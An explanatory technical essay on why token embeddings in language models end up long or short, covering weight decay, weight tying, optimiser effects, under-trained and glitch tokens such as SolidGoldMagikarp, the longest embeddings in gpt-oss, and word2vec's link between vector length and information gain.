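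For tokens that do occur, updates and decay work against each other. Suppose that each appearance moves an input embedding a distance *s* in a direction unrelated to its current one, and that the token appears in a fraction *q* of the batches. On average, the squared length then gains *qs*² per step, while decay removes about 2*ηλ* times the squared length, with *η* for the learning rate and *λ* for the decay setting. The two balance when

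length = *s* √(*q* / 2*ηλ*).

Under these assumptions, the embedding of a token that appears in every batch would end up ten times as long as that of a token that appears in 1% of them. Real differences are much smaller, partly because updates to an embedding are not random and partly because training may end before the balance is reached. Still, the calculation shows how input embeddings could lengthen with frequency, regardless of what the tokens mean.

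### Growth behind a normalisation layer

Updates can also lengthen a vector when its length has no effect on the loss. Suppose the model reads a vector *v* only through a normalisation layer, so that multiplying *v* by any positive number changes nothing. Moving *v* along its own direction then leaves the loss unchanged, which means that the gradient *g* has no component in that direction. The two are at right angles, and a step with learning rate *η* gives

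‖*v* − *ηg*‖² = ‖*v*‖² + *η*²‖*g*‖².

The squared length increases at every step unless the gradient is zero. A vector of length 5 that takes 100 steps of length 1, each at a right angle to its current direction, reaches a length of √125, or about 11.2. Growth slows as the vector gets longer, because doubling its length halves the gradient. A long vector of this kind has had many updates or large ones. Updates lengthen it even if they only move it back and forth between two directions.

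Input embeddings come close to this case, because the first layer uses only a normalised copy of them. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) finds that the normalised vectors still contain information about token frequency, so frequency isn't encoded only in the norm.

The derivation holds only roughly for embeddings. The original, unnormalised vector stays in the residual stream, where its length affects how much each later update changes the direction of the sum, so the loss depends somewhat on length. Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so its steps are generally not at right angles to the vector even when the gradient is. Weight decay also shrinks the vector. The derivation does not hold at all for output embeddings, tied or not, because their length directly affects the scores.

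### What weight tying changes

In a tied model, each token's row receives gradient from the output side at every position and from the input side only when the token appears. Lopardo and colleagues concluded that the output side dominates. Their main evidence is a comparison of tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters.

Two separately trained models use different coordinates, so the researchers first fitted a transformation from one embedding matrix to the other. They then computed the cosine between each token's two vectors and averaged it over tokens. They also compared GPT-Neo-2.7B, which ties its input and output embeddings, with Pythia-2.8B, a similar model that does not.

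| Average cosine after alignment | OLMo, rotation only | OLMo, any linear map | GPT-Neo and Pythia, any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied matrix and untied output matrix | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Tied matrix and untied input matrix | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Untied input and untied output matrix | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The tied matrix is no more similar to an input matrix than an ordinary output matrix is (the baseline in the last row), so this comparison gives no sign that its use as an input matrix has changed it much.

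Tied embeddings also tend to resemble untied output embeddings more than input embeddings when compared by nearest neighbours, a method that needs no fitted transformation. On average, a token in the tied OLMo matrix shares 73% of its ten nearest neighbours with the untied output matrix and 50% with the input matrix. For Qwen3 the figures are 71% and 37%, but the tied model has 4 billion parameters and the untied one 8 billion. The difference is small when tied GPT-Neo is compared with untied Pythia, at 41% for the output matrix and 37% for the input matrix. The two OLMo runs also used different versions of the training data, so tying may not explain every difference between them.

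The norms follow the same pattern. After 10,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens, the untied input norms had barely changed. In both the untied output matrix and the tied matrix, however, norms rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then fell for the most frequent tokens. The longest embeddings in this model therefore belonged to fairly common tokens, while the rare and the most common tokens were closer to the origin.

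The input curve is flat because it was measured early in training, and input embeddings change slowly at first. By step 20,000, the output embeddings of the untied OLMo-1B had an average cosine of 0.56 with their starting values, while the input embeddings were still at 0.87. In Pythia-1B, the averages at the end of training were 0.21 for output embeddings and 0.32 for input embeddings, so the input embeddings had moved almost as far from their starting directions as the output embeddings had.

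Lopardo and colleagues attribute the resemblance between tied matrices and output matrices to larger gradients from the output side. During the first 1,000 steps of a tied run, the output side accounted for about 70% of the total gradient, measured by gradient norms. To test this explanation, they trained one tied model normally and another with the input gradients multiplied by 5. After 10,000 steps, the second model's matrix was slightly more similar to the untied input matrix than the first model's was (0.222 versus 0.216) and slightly less similar to the output matrix (0.369 versus 0.384).

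Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they close only about an eighth of the gap, and each figure comes from a single run. If the input side normally supplies 30% of the gradient, multiplying that part by 5 should raise its share to about two thirds, but the matrix still resembled an output matrix. One likely reason is that a token absent from the batch has an input-side gradient of zero, which multiplication doesn't change. Most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, and the average cosine weights all tokens equally. How often each side supplies a gradient may therefore matter more than how large the gradients are. The experiment measured similarity between the matrices and did not test what makes the norms rise and fall.

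Tying seems to impair the early layers. Lopardo and colleagues trained a simple translator to turn each layer's hidden states into predictions of the next token. At the input layer, these predictions differed from the model's final ones by 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 bits in the untied one. Later layers may compensate for this. Raising the input gradients did not consistently improve benchmark results.

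### Are frequent tokens longer or shorter?

Measurements disagree about whether frequent tokens have shorter or longer embeddings, and some show both patterns in one matrix. Researchers often state as a general fact that frequent tokens have shorter embeddings. Bernas and colleagues describe this as established by earlier research, including the study of word2vec vectors by Oyama and colleagues. In transformers, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* finds a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's count and the variance of its embedding's coordinates, so rare tokens tend to have longer embeddings. In GPT-2, too, the longest embeddings tend to belong to tokens the model rarely produces.

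| Embeddings | Weights | How the norm varies with frequency |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, input, 10,000 steps | untied | nearly flat |
| OLMo-1B, output, 10,000 steps | untied | rises, then falls |
| OLMo-1B, shared, 10,000 steps | tied | rises, then falls |
| Models trained with standard Adam | tied | correlation −0.41 to −0.66 |
| The same models with Coupled Adam | tied | correlation +0.69 to +0.87 |
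| Qwen3.8-27B, input, finished | untied | rises from 0.78 to 1.11, then dips to 1.05 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, output, finished | untied | no correlation (0.03) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, input, finished | untied | rises to 0.96, then falls to 0.79 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, input, finished | untied | rises from 1.57 to 1.75 |

For each of 13 combinations of model size and amount of data, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained models with the same architecture on the same text, changing only whether the embeddings were optimised with standard Adam or Coupled Adam. Frequent tokens had shorter embeddings in every model trained with standard Adam and longer ones in every model trained with Coupled Adam. The two optimisers' test losses differed by no more than about 0.06, so both sets of models predicted text about equally well. If length measured importance, rare tokens would matter most in the first set and frequent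 tokens in the second.

The sign may flip because the optimizers scale gradients differently. Standard Adam magnifies the updates to rare tokens, moving them far in a shared direction, while frequent tokens get enough opposing updates to stay closer to the origin. With Coupled Adam or plain gradient descent, rare tokens receive only tiny updates and stay near their short starting vectors, while frequent tokens move farther. Models whose embeddings were trained with plain gradient descent also showed a positive correlation between frequency and length, of 0.71 to 0.76 at the best learning rates.

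A separate input matrix does not receive these pushes, so a rare token's vector stays near its starting length or shrinks under weight decay. This would explain why norms in the finished Qwen and MiniMax input matrices rise with token frequency over most of the range. Decay should also reduce the length that rare output embeddings gain from early pushes. The Coupled Adam experiments used no decay on embeddings, so that added length remained.

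The correlation also changes during training. In the 125-million-parameter model with standard Adam, it went from −0.54 after 5 billion tokens to −0.66 after 20 billion. An input matrix measured early in training can show no relation to frequency, as OLMo's does, and develop one later.

Part of the disagreement comes from the statistics. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk correlated the norm with the token's raw share of the text. In their smaller experiments, the most frequent token made up 3.7% of the text, while the average share in a vocabulary of 50,000 is 0.002%. A few hundred very common tokens therefore dominate the correlation. The OLMo output curve rises over most of the frequency range and falls only at the top, so it could produce a negative correlation with raw share but a positive rank correlation.

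Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the correlation between frequency and norm changes sign depending on which tokens are included. In Qwen3.5-9B, the median input norm rises with token frequency up to about 1 in 180,000 tokens, then falls. The researchers
 looked at a group of byte tokens, which represent pieces of characters that have no token of their own. These tokens were mostly more frequent than the peak, and their frequency and norm had a rank correlation of −0.65, so the more frequent ones tended to have smaller norms. In the rarer half of the vocabulary, more frequent tokens tend to have larger norms.

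It is less clear why norms fall for the most frequent tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these tokens get pulled towards the mean direction and lose length, but they did not test this. The peak comes at different frequencies in Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, which have the same vocabulary, so the way the tokenizer splits text cannot explain it. The token frequencies are also estimates from 540 megabytes of public text, because the developers haven't published the training data.

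Bernas and colleagues measured how far each embedding moved from its own average position across the saved checkpoints of a training run, leaving out the earliest phase. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. In EuroBERT, a multilingual model trained to fill in masked words, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller version and +0.1 for the larger. The result for Pythia and SmolLM2 shows that frequent tokens move less late in training, but not that they are closer to the origin, because an embedding can settle early at any distance from it.

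## Which vocabulary tokens have unusually long or short embeddings

The shortest input embeddings mostly belong to tokens that never occurred in training. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the longest belong to words like "accordingly" and to Chinese gambling advertisements. If length measured importance, the shortest would belong to filler such as "the" and "of", and the longest to key concepts.

### The short end: tokens missing from the training text

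Developers usually build a model's vocabulary before they train the model, and often from different text. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces into longer tokens. A string that appears often in the vocabulary's source text gets its own token, even if the model's training text never contains it. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several long tokens of the code model StarCoder2 to a single document demonstrating how long a Java variable name can be. Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, such as "TheNitrome", a piece of the username "TheNitromeFan".

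Land and Bartolo look for such under-trained tokens in the model's weights. In an untied model, they rank tokens by the norm of the input embedding, because an absent token's row stays short or shrinks. In a tied model, where the output side updates every row, they use direction instead. They average the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, which gives a reference vector *u*, and compute for each token *i*

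1 − cos(*e*ᵢ, *u*).

A small value makes the token a suspect, because training pushes all unused tokens in much the same direction.

They then test the lowest-ranked 2% of tokens with three prompts that should make the model repeat the token. One prompt shows a device that echoes its input and includes 19 earlier examples of it returning the token unchanged. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% on all three prompts.

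The open model OLMo v1.7 has public training data, so Land and Bartolo could compare their indicators with actual token counts. The indicators tracked token frequency across ten orders of magnitude. When prompted to repeat the 993 tokens with the shortest input embeddings, the model failed on 175. When Land and Bartolo tested all 49,575 eligible tokens, it failed on 191, so the shortest 2% contained about nine in ten of the failures. The model could still repeat most of the tokens in that 2%.

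Which tokens end up short depends on how closely the text used to build the vocabulary matches the text used to train the model. GPT-NeoX-20B used one dataset for both, and only 10 of its 993 suspects failed. OLMo v1.7 reuses that vocabulary with different training text, which is why 175 of its suspects failed. In Qwen1.5-32B, which extends a vocabulary from OpenAI, 2,450 of 2,966 suspects failed. Training settings matter too. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, and the norms of its input embeddings did not reveal the unused tokens.

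Two studies from November 2026 confirm the pattern in newer models. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched 291 open model repositories for input embeddings shorter than a millionth, counting only tokens that ordinary text can produce. They found some in 67 of 190 untied models and in none of 101 tied ones. OLMoE, an untied model, had 251. None of those tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from its training data, and 250 of the embeddings had almost the same length, about 3 trillionths, roughly what weight decay alone would leave.

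Zhang and colleagues examined byte tokens in four models. UTF-8, the standard way to store text as bytes, never uses 13 of the 256 possible byte values. In all four models, exactly these 13 had far shorter input embeddings than the other non-ASCII bytes. Some rare but valid bytes never occurred in the researchers' own 540 megabytes of text but had embeddings of ordinary length, which suggests that they occurred in the much larger training sets.

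In an untied model, a very short input embedding is reliable evidence about the model's training, but weak evidence of what the token means. Liu and colleagues found near-zero embeddings for pieces of Telugu and Basque words, for Mongolian words, and for the tag that opens a user's turn in a chat. These tokens matter a great deal to anyone who writes Telugu or builds a chatbot. Of the near-zero tokens they sampled, 92% had output embeddings at least 0.3 times as long as the vocabulary's median, so a token's embedding can be extremely short in the input matrix and fairly ordinary in length in the output matrix.

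Short vectors can also have large effects. Some newer models carry context forward through gates that multiply it by a function of the current token, and a near-zero embedding can close these gates and make its own gradient explode. When Liu and colleagues continued training one such model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, on Telugu, 62 vocabulary tokens with near-zero embeddings made up only about 32 of every million training tokens. Their gradients still overflowed the training software's number format, and the software discarded the whole batch's update on about a fifth of the steps. Ordinary transformers mostly avoid this problem because attention adds normal-sized vectors from earlier tokens.

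### SolidGoldMagikarp

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) made under-trained tokens widely known. Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters and looked up the token nearest each cluster's centre. The same odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Given other such tokens, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 replied "You are a banana" in one case and with evasions and insults in others.

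The likely cause is the same mismatch between vocabulary and training text. The strings resemble Reddit usernames, game logs and the internals of shopping sites. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that many of the 141 known glitch tokens never occur in 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public text collection. The list *glitch token catalog almost a full clear* starts from the rarest GPT-2 tokens in that collection and reports that most of those tested behave as glitch tokens.

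Many of the odd tokens were among the closest to the centroid of the whole vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that they were the closest to the origin. Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), showed that whether the odd tokens are close to the centroid depends on the model. The table gives distances from the centroid in three models with the same 50,257 tokens.

| Model | Average token | " TheNitrome" | Among the nearest tokens | Among the farthest tokens |
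|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.39 | 1.54 | " externalToEVA", control characters | "SPONSORED", "soDeliveryDate", "theless" |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.84 | 3.32 | "'re", " It", " That" | "rawdownload", control characters |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.06 | " attRot", " SolidGoldMagikarp" | "gif", "kids", "journal" |

" TheNitrome" is one of the tokens nearest the centroid in GPT-2 small and one of the farthest in GPT-2 XL. Its meaning is the same in both models, so meaning can't explain the difference. Glitch tokens also lie at different distances within a single model. In GPT-2 small, four of the 20 farthest tokens are on the glitch list, alongside word endings such as "theless" and "lihood", but the glitch token " gmaxwell" lies at close to the average distance.

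Weight tying partly explains where the embeddings of unused tokens end up. Both GPT-2 models use the same weights for input embeddings and the output layer, so training updates a token's embedding even if the token never occurs. But tying alone doesn't explain why unused tokens end up near the centroid in one tied model and far from it in another.

For GPT-J, which has separate matrices, the first guess was more accurate than it seemed. The centroid has a length of 1.718, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies 0.063 from it, so the token's norm is between 1.66 and 1.78. That is at the bottom of the range of 1.74 to 2.24 that mwatkins observed, and Land and Bartolo found the token in GPT-J by looking for short input embeddings. But it stands out far more by its distance from the centroid, which is one-sixteenth of the average, than by its norm, which is only about 10 to 15% below average.

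These rows are surprisingly close together and far from the origin. Unused input embeddings should keep their separate random directions and at most shrink. Perhaps GPT-J's embeddings all include the same added vector, which would also explain much of the centroid's length.

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that tokens near the centroid are harder to repeat. After being shown three examples of repetition, GPT-2 XL repeated 43 of 85 glitch tokens, compared with 18 for GPT-2 small and 17 for GPT-J. This fits their suspicion, but with only three models, the difference could easily have another cause. Their strangest examples came from GPT-3 and ChatGPT, whose embeddings were not public, so nobody could check where the tokens lay in those models.

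### The long end: gpt-oss

The most detailed analysis of the longest embeddings is Lennart Finke's, published in September 2025. Finke plotted the norms of the token embeddings in gpt-oss, probably in the larger version, gpt-oss-120b. The model shares its vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens with GPT-4o and GPT-5.

About 936 tokens form a separate group with norms near 2. They are mostly reserved tokens, along with bytes that rarely or never appear on their own in valid text. Judging by the figures in *Kronecker Embeddings*, typical embeddings in this model have norms around 100, so the short group is easy to recognise as unused.

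The longest English embeddings look quite different from a list of key concepts:

| Token | Norm |
|---|---|
| " accordingly" | 246.7 |
| " code" | 243.7 |
| "ocode" | 235.1 |
| "The" | 233.2 |
| " settings" | 231.2 |
| "Moreover" | 229.0 |

"This", "Let's", " logic" and " thereby" follow closely. Finke described these tokens as either very common or typical of reasoning, especially reasoning about code. " code" and " logic" are reasonable candidates for important concepts, but "ocode" is only a word fragment, probably from "pseudocode", which the tokenizer splits into " pseud" and "ocode".

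Among tokens with non-ASCII characters, the longest embeddings had norms of about 195 to 214. About half of the 21 tokens Finke listed are Chinese phrases from gambling, spam and adult sites, such as "Daily Good Lottery". Most of the others are in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, including its word for the coronavirus. Some of these tokens clearly refer to something, but it is hard to argue that a lottery slogan is among the most important concepts in a general-purpose model.

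Finke also reported, without giving a figure, that the long vectors are on average more similar to one another in cosine similarity. This similarity counts against reading their length as a sign that they are distinct. Finke added that the long vectors are always far from the mean, which follows from their length. The centroid is only 22 from the origin, so a vector of length 200 must be at least 178 from the centroid.

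### Can the models read their longest tokens?

Finke tested which of the junk tokens had occurred in training by asking five OpenAI models to translate the 50 longest Chinese ones and name the language of each, four times per token. Anthropic's Claude 4, included as a control, always answered correctly, but the OpenAI models often failed. In the published table, which has 49 rows, gpt-oss-120b was right all four times for 10 tokens and wrong all four times for 26. All five OpenAI models failed every time on 11 tokens.

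Finke concluded that the recognised tokens had occurred in training and that many of the others probably had not. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second is hard to reconcile with the norms. One lottery phrase that no model translated has a norm of 207.7. If it had never occurred in training, the norm of its input embedding should have stayed near 2, like those of the unused tokens, unless the developers initialised the two groups differently. More likely, the phrase did occur, but in contexts from which the models could learn little about its meaning.

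The number of correct answers for a phrase had a rank correlation of 0.448 with its number of hits in a GitHub search. Some GitHub repositories contain spam or lists of phrases for content filters to block, so the models may have encountered the phrases there. Finke acknowledged that phrases with many hits on GitHub may simply be more common everywhere. The correlation also concerns recognition rather than length. All 50 tokens were long, so the test can't show whether the models do any better with shorter Chinese tokens.

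*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) suggests a larger source. It estimates from one group of tokens in the same vocabulary that web pages related to a single adult-film performer could make up 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. OpenAI has not published the data needed to check this estimate. If it is roughly right, some of the junk was not rare in training.

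Land and Bartolo found that GPT-4o mishandles some junk tokens from Chinese advertisements. In gpt-oss, similar tokens have embeddings about twice as long as is typical, so a search for the shortest embeddings would miss them.

### Why the long vectors might be long

Finke proposed two explanations for the English list. One is that reinforcement learning on code may have come last in training, while weight decay shrank the embeddings of tokens that stage didn't use. If so, a version of the model from before that stage should not have " code" and " accordingly" near the top of the list, and the embeddings of tokens absent from that stage should have become shorter during it. OpenAI hasn't released that earlier version. This explanation also makes the lottery phrases harder to understand, because their embeddings should have shrunk along with everything else outside the code and reasoning data.

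Or perhaps tokens used in reasoning affect the loss so much that they get larger updates. This explanation is the closest to the original claim, and it predicts that, among equally frequent tokens, removing those with longer embeddings would do more damage to the model's reasoning. Nobody has reported that test for gpt-oss. The explanation is also doubtful if OpenAI used an optimiser that rescales gradients, as Adam does, because a token whose gradients are always large would not get correspondingly large updates.

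The junk tokens may have long embeddings because Adam magnifies updates to rare tokens. This would predict that they occurred in training, but rarely. However, the size of their norms is hard to explain this way. A gpt-oss embedding has 2,880 coordinates, so a norm of 200 means a typical coordinate of about 3.7. With common Adam settings, an isolated occurrence moves each coordinate by about six times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, reaching 3.7 would take more than 600 occurrences, all pushing the same way. Either the learning rate for embeddings was much higher or these tokens weren't so rare.

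The mechanism that Schakel and Wilson described for word2vec may better explain why the junk tokens have long, similar vectors. A gambling phrase that always appears among other gambling phrases would get consistent updates, so its vector would grow and end up pointing the same way as theirs. If so, tokens with less varied contexts should have longer vectors than other tokens of the same frequency. This mechanism can't explain "The" and "This", whose contexts vary widely, so the two lists may well have different causes.

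Commenters raised two objections to Finke's reading. The first was that it assumes weight decay on the embeddings and separate input and output matrices, neither of which Finke had established. The group near 2 makes separate matrices likely, because training on the output side would have changed those rows in a tied matrix. Weight decay remains unconfirmed, since unused embeddings that started with a length of 2 and never changed would also form this group. Developers differ on whether to use it, as OLMoE applied weight decay to its embeddings while OLMo 2 exempts them. The second objection was that many factors affect a norm, so only removing or altering the vectors could show what they do.

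### Do other models show the same pattern?

The findings about the shortest embeddings have replicated well in other untied models. There is much less evidence about the longest embeddings, because neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues list the tokens that have them. However, Zhang and colleagues' frequency curves show that in three of their four models, the most frequent tokens have shorter input embeddings than moderately frequent ones. This suggests that gpt-oss is unusual in having words like "The" and "This" among its longest embeddings.

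*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) did find the unwanted vocabulary when it analysed the output matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B. It identified the directions along which the matrix's rows extend the most, and some of the strongest contained clusters of what the paper calls ethically concerning vocabulary. The paper concludes that these tokens were over-represented in the training text, unlike glitch tokens, which were under-represented.

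That may be right, but a strong direction in an output matrix is weak evidence that its tokens are frequent. A strong direction requires many rows to share a large component, and training can also produce this by pushing rare tokens away from the same hidden states. Token counts from the training text would settle the question, but Qwen's developers have not published that text.

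## When a longer word vector does carry more information

The best case for treating vector length as a measure of information comes from word2vec. Schakel and Wilson described how a word that always appears in similar contexts gets consistent updates, which make its vector grow. Oyama and colleagues later derived that, after two adjustments, a word vector's squared length is approximately twice the word's information gain.

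The formula works well for many words, but it is least accurate for those with the highest information gain. The claim about outlying vectors is mostly about these words.

### Skip-gram with negative sampling

The formula concerns skip-gram with negative sampling, the version of word2vec that Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. Skip-gram learns to predict which words appear near a given word. A softmax over a vocabulary of a hundred thousand words or more would make every training step slow, so negative sampling instead adjusts the vectors to distinguish real pairs of neighbouring words from fake ones. For each real pair in the text, such as "June" and "conference", the algorithm creates fake pairs by combining "June" with a few randomly drawn noise words.

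Every word has two vectors: a word vector *u* for when it is the given word, and a context vector *v* for when it is the neighbour. The model's odds that a pair is real are exp(*u*·*v*), so a dot product of 0 means even odds. Let *r*ⱼ be word *j*'s share of the given word's neighbours, *q*ⱼ its share of the noise words, and *k* the number of noise words per real pair. A perfectly trained model satisfies

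exp(*u*·*v*ⱼ) = *r*ⱼ / (*k* *q*ⱼ).

Suppose "conference" makes up 2% of the words near "June" and 0.1% of the noise words, with five noise words per real pair. Out of 1,000 real pairs, 20 contain "conference", and so do 5 of the 5,000 noise pairs. The odds that a "June"/"conference" pair is real are 4 to 1, so the dot product of the two words' vectors should be log 4, or about 1.39.

If a word tells you nothing about its surroundings, "conference" makes up the same share of the words near it as of the whole text, say 0.1%. The odds then fall to 1 to 5 and the dot product to −1.61. The two dot products differ by 3.0, which is log 20, because "conference" is 20 times as common near "June" as in the text overall. A word's difference from an uninformative word therefore shows how it changes which words to expect nearby.

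### From neighbours to length

Call the uninformative word's vector *u*₀, and let *d* = *u* − *u*₀. If *p*ⱼ is word *j*'s share of the whole text, then

log(*r*ⱼ / *p*ⱼ) = *d*·*v*ⱼ − *c*,

where *c* is the same for every *j* and makes the shares *r*ⱼ add up to 1. The information gain is the average of this log ratio over the word's neighbours:

information gain = Σⱼ *r*ⱼ log(*r*ⱼ / *p*ⱼ).

Oyama and colleagues turn this into a statement about length using a standard statistical approximation that assumes *d* is small. Let *m* and *s*² be the mean and variance of *d*·*v*ⱼ over the whole text.

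1. Context words with a high *d*·*v*ⱼ are more common near the word than elsewhere. This raises the average of *d*·*v*ⱼ among its neighbours from *m* to about *m* + *s*².
2. To the same accuracy, the constant *c* is *m* + *s*²/2.
3. The information gain is the average in step 1 minus *c*, which leaves *s*²/2.

So twice the information gain is approximately *s*². This variance equals *d*ᵀ*Gd*, where *G* is the covariance matrix of the context vectors, weighted by word frequency. *d*ᵀ*Gd* is therefore a squared length that gives more weight to directions in which the context vectors spread widely.

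Two adjustments turn *s*² into an ordinary squared length. Training never produces *u*₀, so Oyama and colleagues replace it with the frequency-weighted mean of the word vectors, *ū*. They then multiply by the matrix square root of *G*:

*ũ* = *G*^(1/2) (*u* − *ū*), and ‖*ũ*‖² ≈ 2 × information gain.

They liken the multiplication to whitening, a common way to even out a set of vectors by shrinking the directions in which they spread most. The multiplication instead stretches the directions in which the context vectors spread most.

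The formula measures length from *ū*, the position of an uninformative word, which need not be the origin. *ū* is the mean weighted by word frequency, so it also differs from the centroid of the vocabulary, which counts every word once. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) point out in *Zipfian Whitening* that frequent words tend to cluster in one region of the space, so the weighted mean lies close to them, while rare words dominate the unweighted mean.

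*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) applies the same mathematics to whole language models instead of words. It gives each model coordinates based on the log-probabilities the model assigns to a set of texts, and the squared distance between two models approximates twice the KL divergence between them.

### Where the approximation fails

Suppose a language has only two context words, which are equally common overall and have the numbers +1 and −1 as their context vectors. These vectors have mean 0 and variance 1, so neither adjustment changes anything. Near a word with vector *u*, the first context word is exp(2*u*) times as common as the second.

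| Split of the word's neighbours | Vector | Squared length | Twice the information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.20 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| 90/10 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 0.74 |
| 99/1 | 2.30 | 5.28 | 1.27 |

At 60/40, the squared length is almost equal to twice the information gain. At 90/10, it is 64% larger, and at 99/1 it is four times as large. Twice the information gain can never exceed 2 log 2, or 1.39, while the length can grow without limit.

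In this example, the longer vector always belongs to the more informative word. That may not hold if one context word is rarer than the other. Suppose the two context words split 90/10 in the text as a whole. A word whose neighbours split 99/1 has a squared length of 0.52, and twice its information gain is 0.14. For a word whose neighbours split 70/30, the figures are 0.16 and 0.31. The 99/1 word has the longer vector but less than half the information gain. The rare context word is ten times rarer near the 99/1 word than in the text as a whole, which changes its log ratio a lot but barely changes which neighbours to expect.

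*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same approximation for the hidden states of transformers, with an error that grows with the cube of the distance. The words at the top of a real ranking are far outside the range where that error is small. For example, the Lithuanian word "rajonas" has an information gain of 11.31, which means its neighbours are typically about exp(11.31) ≈ 80,000 times as common near it as in the text overall. The derivation no longer applies to a word like that, so any link between length and information has to be established by measurement.

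### The fit on real text

Oyama and colleagues tested the formula on text8, a 17-million-word extract from Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 254,000. They trained 300-dimensional vectors for 100 passes through the text and computed each word's information gain separately by counting the words within ten places on either side.

Even without the adjustments, squared length was close to a linear function of information gain, with an R² of 0.831. An R² of 1 would mean that all the words lay exactly on the line. Two simpler measures of information, the negative logarithm of a word's frequency and the entropy of its neighbours (how varied they are), fit much less well, with an R² of about 0.4. So the length of these vectors reflects more than how often a word occurs.

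The adjustments should also bring the slope of the line to 1. The slope was 0.048 for the raw vectors. After the transformation, it was 0.909 when Oyama and colleagues measured from the average of "the", "of" and "and", and 1.384 when they measured from the mean of all the words. Perhaps the raw vectors fit a line so well because the context vectors spread about equally in every direction. If so, the transformation would mostly rescale the word vectors.

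But the R² of 0.831 comes from only the 1,820 words that occur more than 1,000 times, less than 1% of the vocabulary. Oyama and colleagues left out rarer words because those words' vectors and information gains were unstable. The fit is therefore good evidence about common and fairly common words, but little evidence about rarer ones such as "rajonas".

The result also depends on training for enough passes. Vectors trained on a Wikipedia dump of 2.4 billion words gave a very similar line after 100 passes. After 10 passes, there was no such line, and words with fewer than 100 occurrences had short vectors. Oyama and colleagues saw the same shape in the plots of several earlier papers, including Schakel and Wilson's. A rare word can therefore have a short vector because training stopped too early, however much information the word carries. Two sets of published vectors, trained for 5 and 2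 passes, showed the linear relationship only among words that occurred at least 10,000 times.

### Removing the effect of frequency

Rare words score high on information gain partly because of sampling error. A word that occurs once in text8 has only 20 neighbours. If they are all different, and each makes up 1 in 1,000 words of the text, then each is 50 times as frequent among the word's neighbours as in the whole text. The information gain is therefore log 50, or 3.9, which is about 100 times the score of "the". Any other word that occurred only in that place would get the same score.

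To measure this error, Oyama and colleagues randomly shuffled the words in the corpus. Shuffling keeps every word's frequency but destroys any connection between a word and its neighbours. In an infinitely long shuffled text, every word's information gain would be zero, so any gain measured in the shuffled corpus is sampling error. They averaged each word's gain over ten shuffles and subtracted that average from its original score.

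Training new vectors on each shuffled text would have taken too long, so they instead grouped words of similar frequency, found the squared length that only 3% of each group fell below, and subtracted it from the squared length of every word in the group. This correction treats the shortest vectors at each frequency as a measure of pure noise. If nearly all words of some frequency are informative, it also removes part of the real signal. Corrected lengths are therefore best for comparing words of similar frequency, the comparison that Schakel and Wilson recommended.

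The ranking with "rajonas" at the top uses uncorrected scores. Its top ten also includes "stenella", a genus of dolphins, "landesverband", German for a regional association, and the Latin words "auditum" and "factum". All of them occurred at least ten times, but sampling error probably still contributes a lot to their scores. The rest of the score reflects real information, because a Latin word in an English text is an excellent sign that more Latin is nearby.

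### Proper nouns, broader terms and keywords

Oyama and colleagues tested whether vector length identifies words that people would consider specific. They used the raw vectors, without centring or transforming them. For the test on nouns, they report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen proper noun has a higher score than a randomly chosen verb or adjective.

| Test | Chance | Squared length | Corrected | Information gain | Corrected |
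|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper nouns against verbs (AUC) | 0.5 | 0.656 | 0.842 | 0.651 | 0.826 |
| Proper nouns against adjectives (AUC) | 0.5 | 0.626 | 0.728 | 0.613 | 0.699 |
| Broader against narrower terms (accuracy) | 50% | 59.5% | 68.8% | 57.2% | 64.4% |

The correction made a large difference. After it, a proper noun scored higher than a verb about five times in six. The true separation may be even better, because text8 has no capital letters and the list of proper nouns included words that are usually common nouns, such as "storm", "sale" and "comfort". In a sample of the nouns, these words had low information gains, while "Honda", "Interpol" and "Gabon" were near the top.

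Squared length did slightly better than the information gain it is supposed to approximate. One possible reason is that fitting the counts of 254,000 words into 300 dimensions during training smooths out some of the noise in the counts.

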